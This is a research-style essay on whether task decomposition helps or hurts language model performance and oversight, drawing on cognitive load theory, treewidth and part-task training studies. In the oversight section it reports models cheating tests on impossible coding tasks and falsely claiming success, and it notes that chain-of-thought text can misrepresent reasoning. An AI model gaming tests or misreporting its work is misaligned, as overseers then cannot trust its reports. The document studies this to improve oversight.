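# Instructional design research and task decomposition in the oversight of language models

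## Background: teaching complex tasks and overseeing language models

Instructional design is the study of how to arrange material and exercises so that people learn from them. Since the 1980s, researchers in the field have tested when it helps to split a complex task into pieces, show a student the finished solution, or present a subject in portions. People who build AI systems or check their output now face a similar choice. A language model is a program that generates text, and its users can give it a large task whole or use decomposition, which means splitting the task into parts, having the model solve or check each part separately, and combining the results. Decomposition can make the final answer better or worse, and nobody has a settled account of which to expect. The teaching experiments are an obvious place to look for one.

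### Working memory, schemas and load

Many of those experiments come from cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s. The theory is based on the limits of working memory, which people use for conscious thinking and which holds only a little information for a short time. In *Cognitive Load Theory and Instructional Design* (2003), Paas, Renkl and Sweller put its capacity at perhaps two or three items when the items are new and interact. Almost any school subject demands more than that, so people need some way around the limit.

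People can get around the limits of working memory by using long-term memory, which can store vast amounts of knowledge as schemas. A schema is organised knowledge that lets a person handle several items as one. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, give reading as their example. Someone fluent in English takes in the word "characteristics" as a single item, while a beginner has to keep track of a row of separate squiggles. They also draw on Adriaan de Groot's chess research, first published in 1946, and conclude that chess skill comes entirely from remembering positions and the best move for each. This is a stronger claim than the theory needs, which is only that working memory limits apply to new material and mostly disappear with familiar material.

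To understand the solution to 3x = 9, a student who is new to such equations has to hold the equation, the division of both sides by 3 and the result x = 3 in mind together, because none of those lines makes much sense without the others. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, count fifteen interacting symbols across the three lines. By contrast, a student can learn chemical symbols one at a time, because Na stands for sodium whatever Cl stands for. A longer list of symbols therefore takes longer to learn but is no more complex.

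Cognitive load theorists use the term element interactivity for the number of pieces of a task that a person must consider together, given what that person already knows. They call the demand of the task itself intrinsic load. Solving 3x = 9 puts a high intrinsic load on a beginner and a low one on a student who has solved hundreds of such equations and recognises the pattern. A teacher can lower this load only by changing the task or what the student knows.

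Extraneous load comes from the way the teacher presents the task. Suppose the beginner gets the equation with no guidance. The student tries a move, compares the result with the goal, tries another, and tries to remember what has already failed. All of this takes up working memory, and most of it teaches no algebra. A worked example, which is a problem shown with its full step-by-step solution, removes the search and leaves the equation exactly as it was. Paas and colleagues treat the two loads as additive, so clumsy presentation does most of its damage when the task already comes close to filling working memory. On an easy task it may do none. (Earlier versions of the theory had a third kind, germane load, for the effort of learning itself. Sweller and colleagues now treat it as the share of working memory that goes to intrinsic load, and no longer as a load of its own.)

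According to the theory, splitting a task also has a drawback. Paas and colleagues use the example of photo editing. A student can learn separately what the controls for colour tone, darkness and contrast do, but each setting changes how the others look, so a student who has only studied them one by one cannot yet edit a photo. Leaving out some of the interacting pieces makes the task easier to take in, but the student must eventually deal with all of them at once, because understanding begins only then.

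### How a language model takes in a task

A language model starts from a prompt, the text that a user sends it. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes between the knowledge that training has left in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the text in its current context, both of which the model can use in its answer.

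The context window limits the length of that text, including the model's own answer. Current Claude models have windows of up to a million tokens, roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of technical documentation, compares the window to working memory. The comparison fits in that a model cannot use information that is in neither the window nor its weights, but it is loose because a person's working memory holds only a few new items.

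Like human working memory, a model's context window works less well as it fills. As the number of tokens grows, models retrieve information from the context less accurately, an effect that engineers call context rot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a 2025 post by the company's engineers, attributes the effect partly to the models' transformer architecture. Every token can draw on every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, which is a million pairs for a thousand tokens and a trillion for a million. Models also get more practice on short texts than on long ones during training. The post describes a gradual decline with no sharp cutoff, unlike the working memory limit of "two or three items".

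Models can also work in steps by writing out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The model computes each step from text that includes the earlier steps, so a partial result stays available as long as it remains in the context window. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of teaching material from a 2023 course on AI safety, describes this as a way of decomposing a task within the model's own output. It also cites a warning from research published that year that the written reasoning can misrepresent why the model gave its answer, so an overseer who reads the steps may not learn how the model reached it.

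All of this can happen within a single call, one request in which the model receives the whole task and answers it. When the task is split over several calls, each call has its own context window, which includes nothing from the other calls unless a person or program passes it on. The interface is what one part of a decomposed task passes to the next. Suppose a user wants to know the risks in a contract and sends each clause in a separate call. For clause 14, the model has a short, clean text to work on. But if clause 14 uses a term that clause 2 defines, and the call doesn't include the definition, the model will probably misread the clause, and its answer may still look sensible.

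Commercial systems routinely make this trade. They often consist of agents, language models that use tools in a loop, and a lead agent may hand parts of its job to subordinate agents. According to Anthropic, a subordinate agent may go through tens of thousands of tokens and often returns a summary of one or two thousand. This keeps the lead agent's context window uncluttered, but the lead agent doesn't see what the summary leaves out. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe a team of 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but currently have trouble when they must deal with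 one another as long-lived peers. This fits the contract example, since an interface is easy to build when the designer can say in advance exactly what one part needs from another.

### Overseeing work that nobody can judge whole

An overseer is the person or model that judges whether another model's work is acceptable. Developers need that judgement before they rely on the work, and also during training, when the model often learns from the overseer's approval and disapproval. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described tasks for which no such signal is readily available, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these jobs, or understand enough of what is happening to judge whether an AI system did them well. Developers could judge an economic policy by the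 growth that follows over a few years, but a model that gets feedback so rarely learns very slowly.

Large outputs are not always hard to oversee. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody needs to read all of it to trust the logic, because a proof checker checks every step.

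Most work cannot be checked automatically the way a formal proof can. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute single out "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a new model. They expect errors in such work to be unusually hard to find, partly because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some of the bad behaviour they cite is still easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The worry is that with later models and subtler tasks, a false report of success would look like a true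 one.

Overseers may also fail to notice when a task is beyond their ability. *AGISF Week 4* describes a 2022 experiment in which non-experts supervised a chatbot on multiple-choice questions. They did fairly well overall but were highly confident in some false answers.

One response is factored oversight, which splits the judgement of a model's work into smaller questions, has people or models answer them separately, and combines the answers into a verdict. The idea grew out of factored cognition, a research programme at the non-profit Ought, which described it in a 2018 talk. In factored cognition, a person in an isolated workspace receives one question and has a short time, such as fifteen minutes, to deal with it. That person can pass sub-questions to other people, who can do the same, creating a tree of questions and answers. Only questions, answers and references to longer documents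 pass between workspaces, so no one can build up hidden understanding, and an outsider can inspect every step. This isolation also makes it hard to solve problems that depend on concepts learned over a long time. Ought's example was a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook, because a reader who gets that far has spent weeks building up concepts that a newcomer with fifteen minutes does not have. Bowkis and colleagues add a difficulty that arises when the answers are combined. Ten small checks may all be correct as far as they go but rest on one shared assumption, and an overseer who counts them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

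Amplification and distillation use decomposition to train a model. In the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, a human expert H works with several copies of a model X, a combination written as Amplifyᴴ(X). In the amplification step, H answers a hard question by putting useful sub-questions to copies of X, one after another, and composing a final answer after a fixed number of rounds. In the distillation step, developers train X to go straight from the original question to the final answer. The improved X provides the copies for the next cycle, so H can take on slightly harder questions, and the process repeats. The finished model does not keep the tree of sub-questions and may reach its answers by quite different means. Christiano and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than treating it as a whole. The scheme depends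 on the assumption that the expert and the copies, working together on pieces, give better answers than a single copy working alone.

### From learners to models

Both proposals therefore need tasks that people can break into parts without ruining the answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that which tasks qualify "remains open". Instructional researchers have studied a related question about students for some forty years. Sweller and colleagues developed cognitive load theory to explain how people take in new information and turn it into lasting knowledge, whereas a model that answers a prompt performs a task and usually learns nothing from it.

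Researchers have only recently applied cognitive load theory to language models. *Cognitive Load-Aware Inference* (2025) borrowed the theory's vocabulary that summer for a method of saving tokens. *CogniLoad* (2025) followed in September with logic puzzles in which researchers can separately set the length, the number of interacting entities and clauses, and the proportion of irrelevant statements. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025), from the same month, shows that such effects can be hard to measure. Three of its models got every question wrong even without distractions, so the experiment could not measure how distractions affected them.

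The most careful attempt so far is by Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*. They changed only how each problem was presented, and tested five open models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When they shuffled the statements of a mathematical word problem together with those of other problems, average accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%. Asking the models to remember a sequence of three words while solving a word problem made almost no difference to accuracy (88.5% against 88.3%). This is perhaps unsurprising, since the three words stay in the context window, where the model can look them up.

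Presentation therefore affects models as well as students, at least small models. Gupta and colleagues did not divide any problem between calls, though, so their results do not settle the larger question of whether findings about learners predict results for models. If they do, the tasks that students cannot master piece by piece should also be the ones that models get wrong when the tasks are split up, and that overseers misjudge when they check the work part by part.

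## Theory: how the parts of a task interact, and five predictions

To test that idea, researchers need a way to tell before an experiment how much the parts of a task depend on one another. Psychologists have ways of counting these dependencies for people, and computer scientists have other measures for logical problems and for transformers. A task that is highly interdependent by one measure may not be by another.

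### Counting the elements

Cognitive load theorists count by hand. Sweller (1994), in *Cognitive Load Theory, Learning Difficulty, and Instructional Design*, did it for a student who is learning to turn a/b = c into a = cb. The student has to take in five things together:

1. Multiply the left side by b, which gives ab/b.
2. Do the same to the right side, so that the two sides stay equal, which gives cb.
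3. The equation is now ab/b = cb.
4. Cancel the b's on the left, which leaves a.
5. The equation is now a = cb.

Each line is easy but serves little purpose without the other four. Sweller therefore puts the element interactivity at five for this student, and at one for most readers of the paper, who learned the procedure long ago and recall it as a single schema. A student who did not yet know that multiplying a/b by b gives ab/b would need the first line split in two, which would raise the element interactivity to six.

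Chen and colleagues counted the same problem in 2023 and got 28. They counted symbols and operations (the denominator b, its removal, the multiplication that removes it), whereas Sweller had counted steps. The expert's count is still one. The beginner's count evidently depends on how finely the researcher divides the task, and nobody has a rule for how finely to divide it. The divisions vary even within the 2023 paper. Chen and colleagues count four interacting elements in memorising the formula for the area of a parallelogram, but only one in memorising sin(A+B) = sin(A)cos(B) + cos(A)sin(B), on the grounds that a student can memorise its pieces independently. It is hard to see why that would be true of the long formula but not the short one.

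Chen and colleagues accept that these counts are estimates. Researchers can only infer what a student already knows from tests or a teacher's judgement, so most experiments compare tasks whose counts differ greatly. Most of the worked counts also come from well-structured subjects such as algebra. A bigger limitation for anyone who wants to split a task is that a count gives the number of interacting elements but not which ones interact with each other, so it doesn't help them decide where to split the task.

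### Relational complexity

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, count only the variables that a person has to relate to one another in a single step. If someone chooses a restaurant by how much money they have, the relation is binary, between money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion matters too, and matters more when there is money to spend, the relation is ternary, because neither factor settles the choice without the other. Adding hunger could make it quaternary.

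Adults can relate at most about four variables at once. Halford and colleagues call this a soft limit and base it mostly on studies of memory and visual scanning. They also cite a survey that asked 30 academics and graduate students for the most complex statistical interaction they could interpret with confidence. The most common answer was a three-way interaction, which relates three factors to an outcome, four variables in all. A task is only as complex as its most complex step, no matter how many steps it has, so counting a box of peas takes a long time but is a simple task.

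People handle complex tasks in two ways. One is chunking, which combines several variables into one. A driver who reads 60 km/h off a dial is treating speed as a single quantity. This is easier to hold in mind, but it no longer shows how speed would change if the same trip took half the time. To work that out, the driver has to go back to distance and time. The other way is segmentation, which splits the task into steps that are each small enough to handle. This requires a plan, and making the plan can be the hardest part. An example is the question "If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow?" Five days before Friday is Sunday, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. Each step is trivial, but finding the right order means dealing with most of the sentence at once, and anyone who divides a task for others has the same problem.

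Halford and colleagues also give a test of whether a split loses anything. Their example has three facts: John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. Each fact relates a person, a game and a place, but two smaller tables can hold them all, one listing who played which game and the other listing where each game was played. Joining the tables on the game gives back exactly the three original facts, so the relation is binary even though it looks ternary.

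If we add a fourth fact, that Mark played soccer at the school, the first table still pairs John with soccer, but the second now pairs soccer with the school. Joining them produces a false entry that nobody recorded, that John played soccer at the school. Splitting by person or by place also creates false entries. Both tables are correct, the mistake appears only when someone combines them, and the false entry looks exactly like the true ones.

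The test needs a complete list of the facts, and contracts and policy proposals don't come with one. Relational complexity also doesn't account for length. That may be reasonable for a person, who can repeat a simple step for hours, but it is an important omission for language models, which use their context less accurately as it fills.

### Treewidth

To decide where to divide a task, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) borrow a measure from graph theory in *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks*. They describe a task as a set of variables, the values each variable may take, and the constraints those values must satisfy. The task's constraint graph has a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that appear in the same constraint.

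A tree decomposition sorts the variables into overlapping groups, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. Every constraint must fit inside at least one bag, and the bags that contain any given variable must form a connected piece of the tree. If the solution for each bag satisfies the constraints in it, and the solutions for neighbouring bags give the same values to the variables they share, the solutions merge into a solution of the whole task. A graph usually has many tree decompositions. The best one keeps its largest bag as small as possible, and the treewidth is the size of that bag minus one.

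Suppose six conference sessions, A to F, need time slots, and each shares a speaker with the next. Sessions with a common speaker cannot run at the same time, so the constraint graph is a chain. The bags AB, BC, CD, DE and EF obey both rules, the largest has two members, and the treewidth is 1. If the sessions are placed in order, whoever places C needs to know only B's slot.

Suppose instead that one person wants to attend all six sessions. Every session now constrains every other. Variables that all constrain one another must appear together in at least one bag, so every split has a bag containing all six sessions, and the treewidth is 5. Dividing the sessions into three pairs would leave twelve of the fifteen constraints between pairs, so three people who each scheduled one pair could all pick the first two slots of the day. With six slots, a pair has 36 possible arrangements and the full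 set has 46,656.

Checking a finished timetable is easier than making one. Even though the treewidth is 5, an overseer can check the fifteen pairs one at a time, looking at only two sessions at once, and miss nothing. But somebody has to list the pairs first. An overseer who receives the timetable in three portions of two sessions each will check only the three pairs that fall within a portion.

Zhou and colleagues' example shows what must pass between bags. Alice must meet Bob and Charlie separately. Bob is free only in the afternoon, while Alice and Charlie are free in the morning and the afternoon. If one call schedules Charlie and returns only "afternoon", Alice has no time left for Bob. If the call instead returns both times that work, a later step can put Charlie in the morning.

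Splitting logic puzzles using a tree decomposition raised two models' completion rates, but treewidth has clear limits as a measure of difficulty for a solver. It is the same for a beginner and an expert, it doesn't reflect how hard any single constraint is to apply, and it applies only to tasks that can be written as constraints. Zhou and colleagues point out that practical tasks are often hard to write this way because the question is ambiguous or the context is fuzzy.

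### Globality degree and bandwidth

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) develops a measure for transformers in particular, called the globality degree. It is the number of input tokens that a transformer must consider together before it can do better than guess. For an input X of n tokens, with answer Y and a tally P of how often each token occurs in X, the globality degree is the size of the smallest set S of positions for which the mutual information I(X[S], P; Y) is at least about 1/nᶜ for some constant c. The tokens in S and the tally together have to carry some usable information about the answer, though perhaps not much.

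Their main example is the cycle task. The input lists the links of a network with 2n points, which form either one ring or two separate rings of n points each, and the model must tell whether two marked points are connected. Any n − 1 of the links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training iterations once n reached 7. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing on a task if and only if its globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They proved the negative half for one variant of the cycle task, under technical assumptions about the neural network and its training, but the rest of the conjecture is unproven.

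Writing out intermediate steps can lower the globality degree. Take the product of k chosen entries in a list of n, where every entry is +1 or −1 and k is at most half of n. Knowing k − 1 of the chosen entries reveals nothing about the product, so the globality degree is k. If the model learns to write the running product after each entry, each step needs only the previous product and the next entry, and the globality degree falls to 2. The model has to write the right steps, though, and Abbe and colleagues extended their negative result to models that have room for notes but no training on what to write in them.

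Treewidth behaves similarly. A rule that six values must multiply to 1 ties all six together and has treewidth 5, but adding the running products as extra variables turns it into a chain of three-variable rules with treewidth 2. Even the six mutually exclusive sessions become a chain if each scheduler passes on a list of the slots already taken. The sessions still depend on each other, but the interface now carries that dependence in a message that gets longer at each step.

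*Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to measure the size of that message. Its method cuts an input in two at an arbitrary point. The second part may use a summary of the first, written without knowledge of what follows, plus a few tokens picked directly from the first part. A problem is easy if a fixed amount of each is enough however long the input gets. Looking up the item at a given position needs one token. Deciding whether a string of bits has more ones than zeros needs a summary that grows slowly with the length, because it has to hold a count. Finding whether a path joins two points in a network needs far more. Schnabel and colleagues also proved that a chain of thought can turn any solvable problem into steps that each need only 2 bits of summary and 3 tokens, though the number of steps may be impractically large.

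The measures can diverge widely, as they do on the majority question. It is formally hard by Schnabel and colleagues' measure but as easy as a task can be by Abbe and colleagues', because the tally alone determines the answer. It also splits well, because each part can return two counts. Both measures describe what happens inside one transformer, not what passes between calls. The globality degree also concerns models that learn a single task from scratch, whereas the models in most decomposition experiments have already trained on a large share of the internet. Only the two measures from psychology account for what the solver already knows.

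### The accuracy arithmetic

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the interfaces. Suppose a task has six parts, a model gets each part right 98% of the time, and errors are independent. If the interfaces are perfect, the whole answer is right 0.98⁶ = 88.6% of the time. If each of the five interfaces preserves what the next part needs only 97% of the time, accuracy drops to 0.98⁶ × 0.97⁵ = 76.1%. A single call with an accuracy of 80% would be less accurate than the pipeline with perfect interfaces but more accurate than the one with imperfect interfaces. If q is the reliability of each interface, the pipeline matches the single call when 0.98⁶ × q⁵ = 0.80, so q must be about 98%.

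In this example, the interfaces have to be about as reliable as the parts. The stronger the single call, the more reliable the interfaces must be. If the single call achieved only 70%, interfaces with 95.4% reliability would be enough. If it achieved 90%, even perfect interfaces would not be enough unless the parts also improved.

The single call's 80% is an assumption here. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) derives such a figure from the growing length of the context. It defines the loss from a step as −log(1 − ε), where ε is the step's chance of failure, so that losses add up where probabilities would multiply. In its running example, an agent reconciles a ledger with 1,000 tokens of instructions and 400 more for each transaction. A single agent's chance of failure per step rises from about 1% at the start to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. A fresh agent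 starts from a 300-token summary and stays near 1%, but every handoff adds a loss of 0.02, equivalent to preserving what matters 98% of the time. Decomposition helps once the context loss it avoids exceeds the loss from the handoffs. Anchan and Sen chose these numbers as plausible and did not measure them. With these numbers, handing over after every transaction starts to help at 22 transactions. If accuracy did not fall with context length, it would never help.

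Anchan and Sen then measured both drawbacks for one model on a real ledger task and calculated that decomposition would start to do better at ten steps. They tested only 20, 50 and 100 steps, and decomposition did better at all three lengths.

Measured interfaces can be much worse than 97%. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ran mathematics problems through a pipeline of four calls. Gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of the problems when each call after the first received only the previous call's output, and 55.5% when those calls also received the original problem. We would expect a drop of that size if each of the three interfaces kept what the next call needed about 65% of the time. The least affected of the three newest models lost 10 points, which corresponds to about 95% per interface.

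The losses depended heavily on what each call passed to the next. In a three-call pipeline, Bu and colleagues had one call list the numerical quantities in the problem. When they told it to include "every relationship stated between them", the loss shrank on all nine models they tested, and for gemma-3-12B it fell from 36.5 points to 7.0. An account based on interacting elements would predict this, since the original list had kept the elements and dropped the interactions.

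Some losses would remain even if every model did its part perfectly. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats the quality of a decomposed answer as a product of three fractions. The task term is the share of the ideal score that the best possible combiner could reach from perfect part answers in the agreed format. The aggregator term is the share of that score that the actual combiner reaches, and the model term is the share that remains after the workers' own mistakes. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list, and one part contains 1 and 9 while another contains 2 and 8. If the worker on each part returns only its second-smallest number, the combiner gets 9 and 8, and even a perfect model can't recover the right answer, 2. If each worker returns its two smallest numbers instead, the combiner has what it needs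 to find the answer.

The assumption of independent errors is the weakest point of the arithmetic. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of tax decisions, notes that pipeline errors are rarely independent. One wrong classification can spoil every later step, and several steps may fail on the same hard cases. If six parts are each right 98% of the time, the whole is right 98% of the time when they all fail on exactly the same cases and 88% when no two ever fail together. Including the five interfaces at 97% widens the range to between 73% and 97%. The illustrative 76.1% is near the bottom of that range, so a real pipeline with the same rates could easily beat the 80% call.

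### Five predictions

Applying a theory of learning to models requires assuming that having to handle many unfamiliar pieces together, which overloads a beginner, also makes a model's answers less reliable. The predictions below follow from the theory only with that assumption, so a failed prediction could mean that the theory is wrong or only that it doesn't apply to models.

The first prediction is that cutting a task helps when few relations cross the cuts and hurts when many do. The chain of sessions and the fully connected set are the two extremes. With few crossing relations, each part gets a shorter and cleaner context, and the interfaces have little to carry. With many, the parts go wrong in ways that better workers cannot fix, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the decomposed system then stays below the best achievable score however good the model is. *When to Use Subagents* (2026)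 takes a similar view and asks whether a task's dependency structure "admits decomposition at all" before asking how many agents to use. An experiment would refute the prediction if it varied only the number of crossing relations, with task length and message format fixed, and found that decomposition did equally well throughout. The format has to stay fixed because a long enough message can carry any relation.

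The second prediction is that working on parts in isolation helps only if a later step handles the whole task, including the relations between its parts. Sweller observes that students can and usually do learn the algebra steps separately at first, since each step alone has low element interactivity. But as with the controls for editing a photo, separate practice does not remove the "irreducible interaction" between the steps. Chen and colleagues suggest that for the hardest material, with many elements that all interact, people may have to learn the elements by rote and combine them afterwards. For a model, the later step would be a call that takes the original problem and the answers to its parts, and works out how those answers affect each other. The prediction would be wrong if pipelines that merely join the answers together did just as well on tasks with many relations between parts.

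The analogy is looser here than for Prediction 1. A student who has practised the steps has new schemas that make the whole task easier, whereas a model has only the same weights as before and some extra text. The earlier work can help the later step only if that text is more useful than the problem alone.

The third prediction is that worked examples help a solver that lacks the procedure, and stop helping or do harm once the solver has it. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller, in *The Expertise Reversal Effect*, explain the classroom finding as a change in element interactivity. An example spares a beginner the search for a solution, but an expert already has the procedure as one element, so the example saves no search and is only more to process. The advantage sometimes shrinks and sometimes reverses, and the theory allows both, which makes the prediction rather easy to satisfy. Clear evidence against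 it would be examples that helped strong models as much as weak ones. The test would need problems that the strong models still often got wrong, because a model that already scores 99% cannot gain much from anything. The theory gives less reason to expect harm in models than in people, because a redundant example takes up a large share of a person's working memory but a tiny share of a context window.

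The fourth prediction is that cuts at natural boundaries help, and that the best size for a part grows with competence. A natural boundary is a place that few relations cross, such as the end of a self-contained argument. The claim about size comes from the way schemas build on one another. According to Sweller, the schemas of basic algebra become single elements when a student moves on to word problems, so a portion that would overwhelm a beginner is manageable for someone more advanced. Larger parts can also help in the example. If the six parts become three parts of two, and a model does each pair as accurately as it would do the two parts separately, only two leaky interfaces remain and accuracy rises from 76.1% to 83.3%, which beats the single call. A weaker model might lose more accuracy on the larger parts than it gained from having fewer interfaces.

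Stronger models may also write better summaries, which would make each cut less harmful and could favour smaller parts. The prediction about size therefore assumes that as models get stronger, their handling of large parts improves faster than the interfaces between parts. It is wrong if stronger models do best with parts no larger than those that suit weaker ones. The claim about boundaries is wrong if cuts at arbitrary points work as well as the same number of cuts at natural ones.

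The fifth prediction is that an overseer who sees the parts separately will catch errors within parts and miss errors between them. Halford and colleagues explain that when a task relates more variables than people can handle, they may fall back on a simpler version, much as a researcher might run an experiment with three factors but analyse only two at a time. Most of the conclusions will be right, but the three-way interaction will go unnoticed. Showing an overseer one part at a time imposes the same limit, even if the overseer can easily handle each part. Suppose a model schedules Alice's meetings with Bob and Charlie for the same time in the afternoon. Each invitation fits the calendars of the two people meeting, so an overseer who checks the invitations separately will approve both and miss the conflict.

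Smaller portions should still make mistakes within a part easier to find, for the same reason that they help a beginner. A fair test of the prediction therefore has to plant errors both within and between parts, and give overseers the same total time whether they see the parts or the whole. The prediction would fail if overseers who saw only the parts caught errors between parts as often as those who saw everything, or if they were no better at catching errors within parts. Adding questions about the relations themselves, as with the fifteen pairs of sessions, would be a different arrangement. The theory doesn't imply that it would miss the same errors, so long as someone knows which relations to ask about.

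## Experiments on human learners

Researchers have tested something close to Predictions 1 to 4 on students, apprentices and adult trainees. In most experiments, two groups study the same material in different ways and then take the same test. Because the tests use different scales, researchers divide the difference between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out individual scores are. The result is an effect size, written d or g. At an effect size of 0.5, the average student in the better group scores higher than about 69% of the other group. A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from many studies.

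### Learning the pieces first

The isolated-elements method first teaches the parts of a complex task separately, then teaches the whole task, including how the parts relate. Pollock, Chandler and Sweller (2002) developed it in *Assimilating complex information*, using four experiments with material that included electrical testing. They suspected that explaining everything at once can exceed a beginner's working memory.

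Each experiment had two phases. One group received the information in phase 1 as separate items to take in one at a time, and received the full explanation in phase 2. The control group received the full explanation in both phases. For an electrical test, the separate items might include which setting to choose and where to attach each lead, but not how one depends on the other.

Novices learned more when they studied the isolated items first, even though they then saw the full explanation only once and the control group saw it twice. Learners who already knew something about the field did equally well either way. Pollock then ran a fifth experiment with people who had taken part in the studies that found no difference, this time on a subject they knew less about, and the isolated items helped them. Because these were the same people, the difference probably came from their knowledge of the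 subject rather than their general ability.

In a 2010 study of accountancy training, Blayney, Kalyuga and Sweller found a sharper split between less and more knowledgeable students. According to Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller's *The Expertise Reversal Effect*, the less knowledgeable students learned more when they began with isolated elements, and the more knowledgeable students learned more from the interacting version. In a later experiment, Blayney and colleagues randomly assigned 104 students either to work on whole accounting problems or to work on their components first. When the problems had many interacting elements, novices again did better starting with the components, and more knowledgeable students did better with whole problems. Neither advantage appeared when the problems had few interacting elements.

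That last result rules out some simpler explanations. If novices just liked short lessons, or paid more attention to them, isolation should have helped on the easy material too.

These experiments support half of Prediction 2, that working on parts in isolation can help when a later step deals with the whole. They don't test whether it helps *only* then, because Pollock's design had no group that studied the isolated items and went straight to the test. The theory gives good reason to expect such a group to do badly, since its members would not have been told how the items relate.

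The benefit of splitting up a task also depends on the learner being new to the subject and the material being complex for that learner. If the same holds for models, splitting a task should not help a model that can already handle it whole.

### Practising parts and practising wholes

Researchers who train people to fly aircraft or operate equipment were asking a similar question long before cognitive load theory existed. They studied part-task training, in which trainees practise each part of a task separately and then practise the whole task.

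In 1963, Naylor and Briggs made the most useful distinction, between a task's complexity, meaning how demanding each part is by itself, and its organisation, meaning the demands that come from the relations between parts. They expected that as the parts became more demanding, practising the whole would be the better method for highly organised tasks, and practising the parts would be better for tasks with little organisation. Their experiment broadly supported this. Their hypothesis is very nearly Prediction 1, with organisation in place of relations that cross the cuts.

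Fifty years later, Wickens and colleagues combined the 22 available studies in a meta-analysis. The figures are in *Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance*, a report for the US Army (Plott, McDermott and colleagues, 2014). The studies contained 65 comparisons between part-task and whole-task training, all with adults. On average, trainees who had practised the parts first performed 13% worse on the final task. The effect size, which the researchers could calculate for only 35 comparisons, was −0.06, or practically zero.

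The average combines very different results for different kinds of task. When people had to perform the parts at the same time in the final task, such as scanning for targets while operating a vehicle, part-task training left them 29% worse off (g = −0.35). When they performed the parts one after another, it made no difference. Wickens and colleagues could predict this pattern before their analysis because a 1985 review by Wightman and Lintern had drawn the same distinction for physical skills.

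Plott and colleagues attribute this disadvantage to a lack of practice at timesharing, the skill of dividing attention between parts, which trainees cannot practise on one part alone. They also report on variable-priority training, which avoids the problem. Trainees do the whole task throughout but concentrate on different aspects of it at different times, so they can focus on one aspect without losing its relations to the rest. The effect size was +0.74, far better than for any version of part-task training in the analysis.

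This is decent evidence for Prediction 1's claim that cuts do harm where parts interact heavily. The evidence that cuts help elsewhere is weaker, since part-task training on sequential tasks only did about as well as whole-task training. Parts that people perform in sequence can also depend on each other heavily, as the lines of an algebraic solution do, so whether parts are performed at the same time is only a rough proxy for how many relations cross the cut. A person who has practised the parts separately still performs the final task with one memory, so nothing in these studies corresponds to one worker passing a bad summary to the next.

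These results seem hard to reconcile with the isolated-elements experiments. In both, people practised the parts before the whole, but the accountancy novices benefited while the trainees did no better or did worse. Differences in experience don't fully explain this, because inexperienced trainees also did worse with part-task training (g = −0.25). A more likely explanation is that the tasks make different demands. An accounting student who knows what each item means can take time to work out how the items relate, whereas a driver has to manage the relations in real time, and part-task training leaves less time to practise that. On the meta-analysis's evidence this is a guess, because none of its comparisons were between the two kinds of task.

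Some of the other breakdowns are difficult to interpret. Part-task training did less harm on difficult tasks (−0.10) than on easier ones (−0.49), which fits the idea that splitting relieves an overloaded learner. But Plott and colleagues count both the number of elements and their interactivity as sources of difficulty, whereas Naylor and Briggs had deliberately separated the two. Part-task training also did harm when an instructor was present (−0.43) but helped when none was (+0.40), which nobody had predicted. Plott and colleagues suggest that instructors may have given feedback that conflicted with the training software, but they say the cause is unclear. Since an unexplained factor can move the result by 0.83, we should be careful in interpreting the effects of the explained factors too.

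None of these trainees had to find mistakes in someone else's work, so the studies provide little evidence about Prediction 5. The closest parallel is that people who had practised parts separately fell behind when the task required them to coordinate the parts. An overseer who sees one part at a time also can't see how the parts are coordinated. But failing to acquire a skill is different from failing to notice an error, so testing the prediction requires experiments on overseers.

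### Studying worked examples

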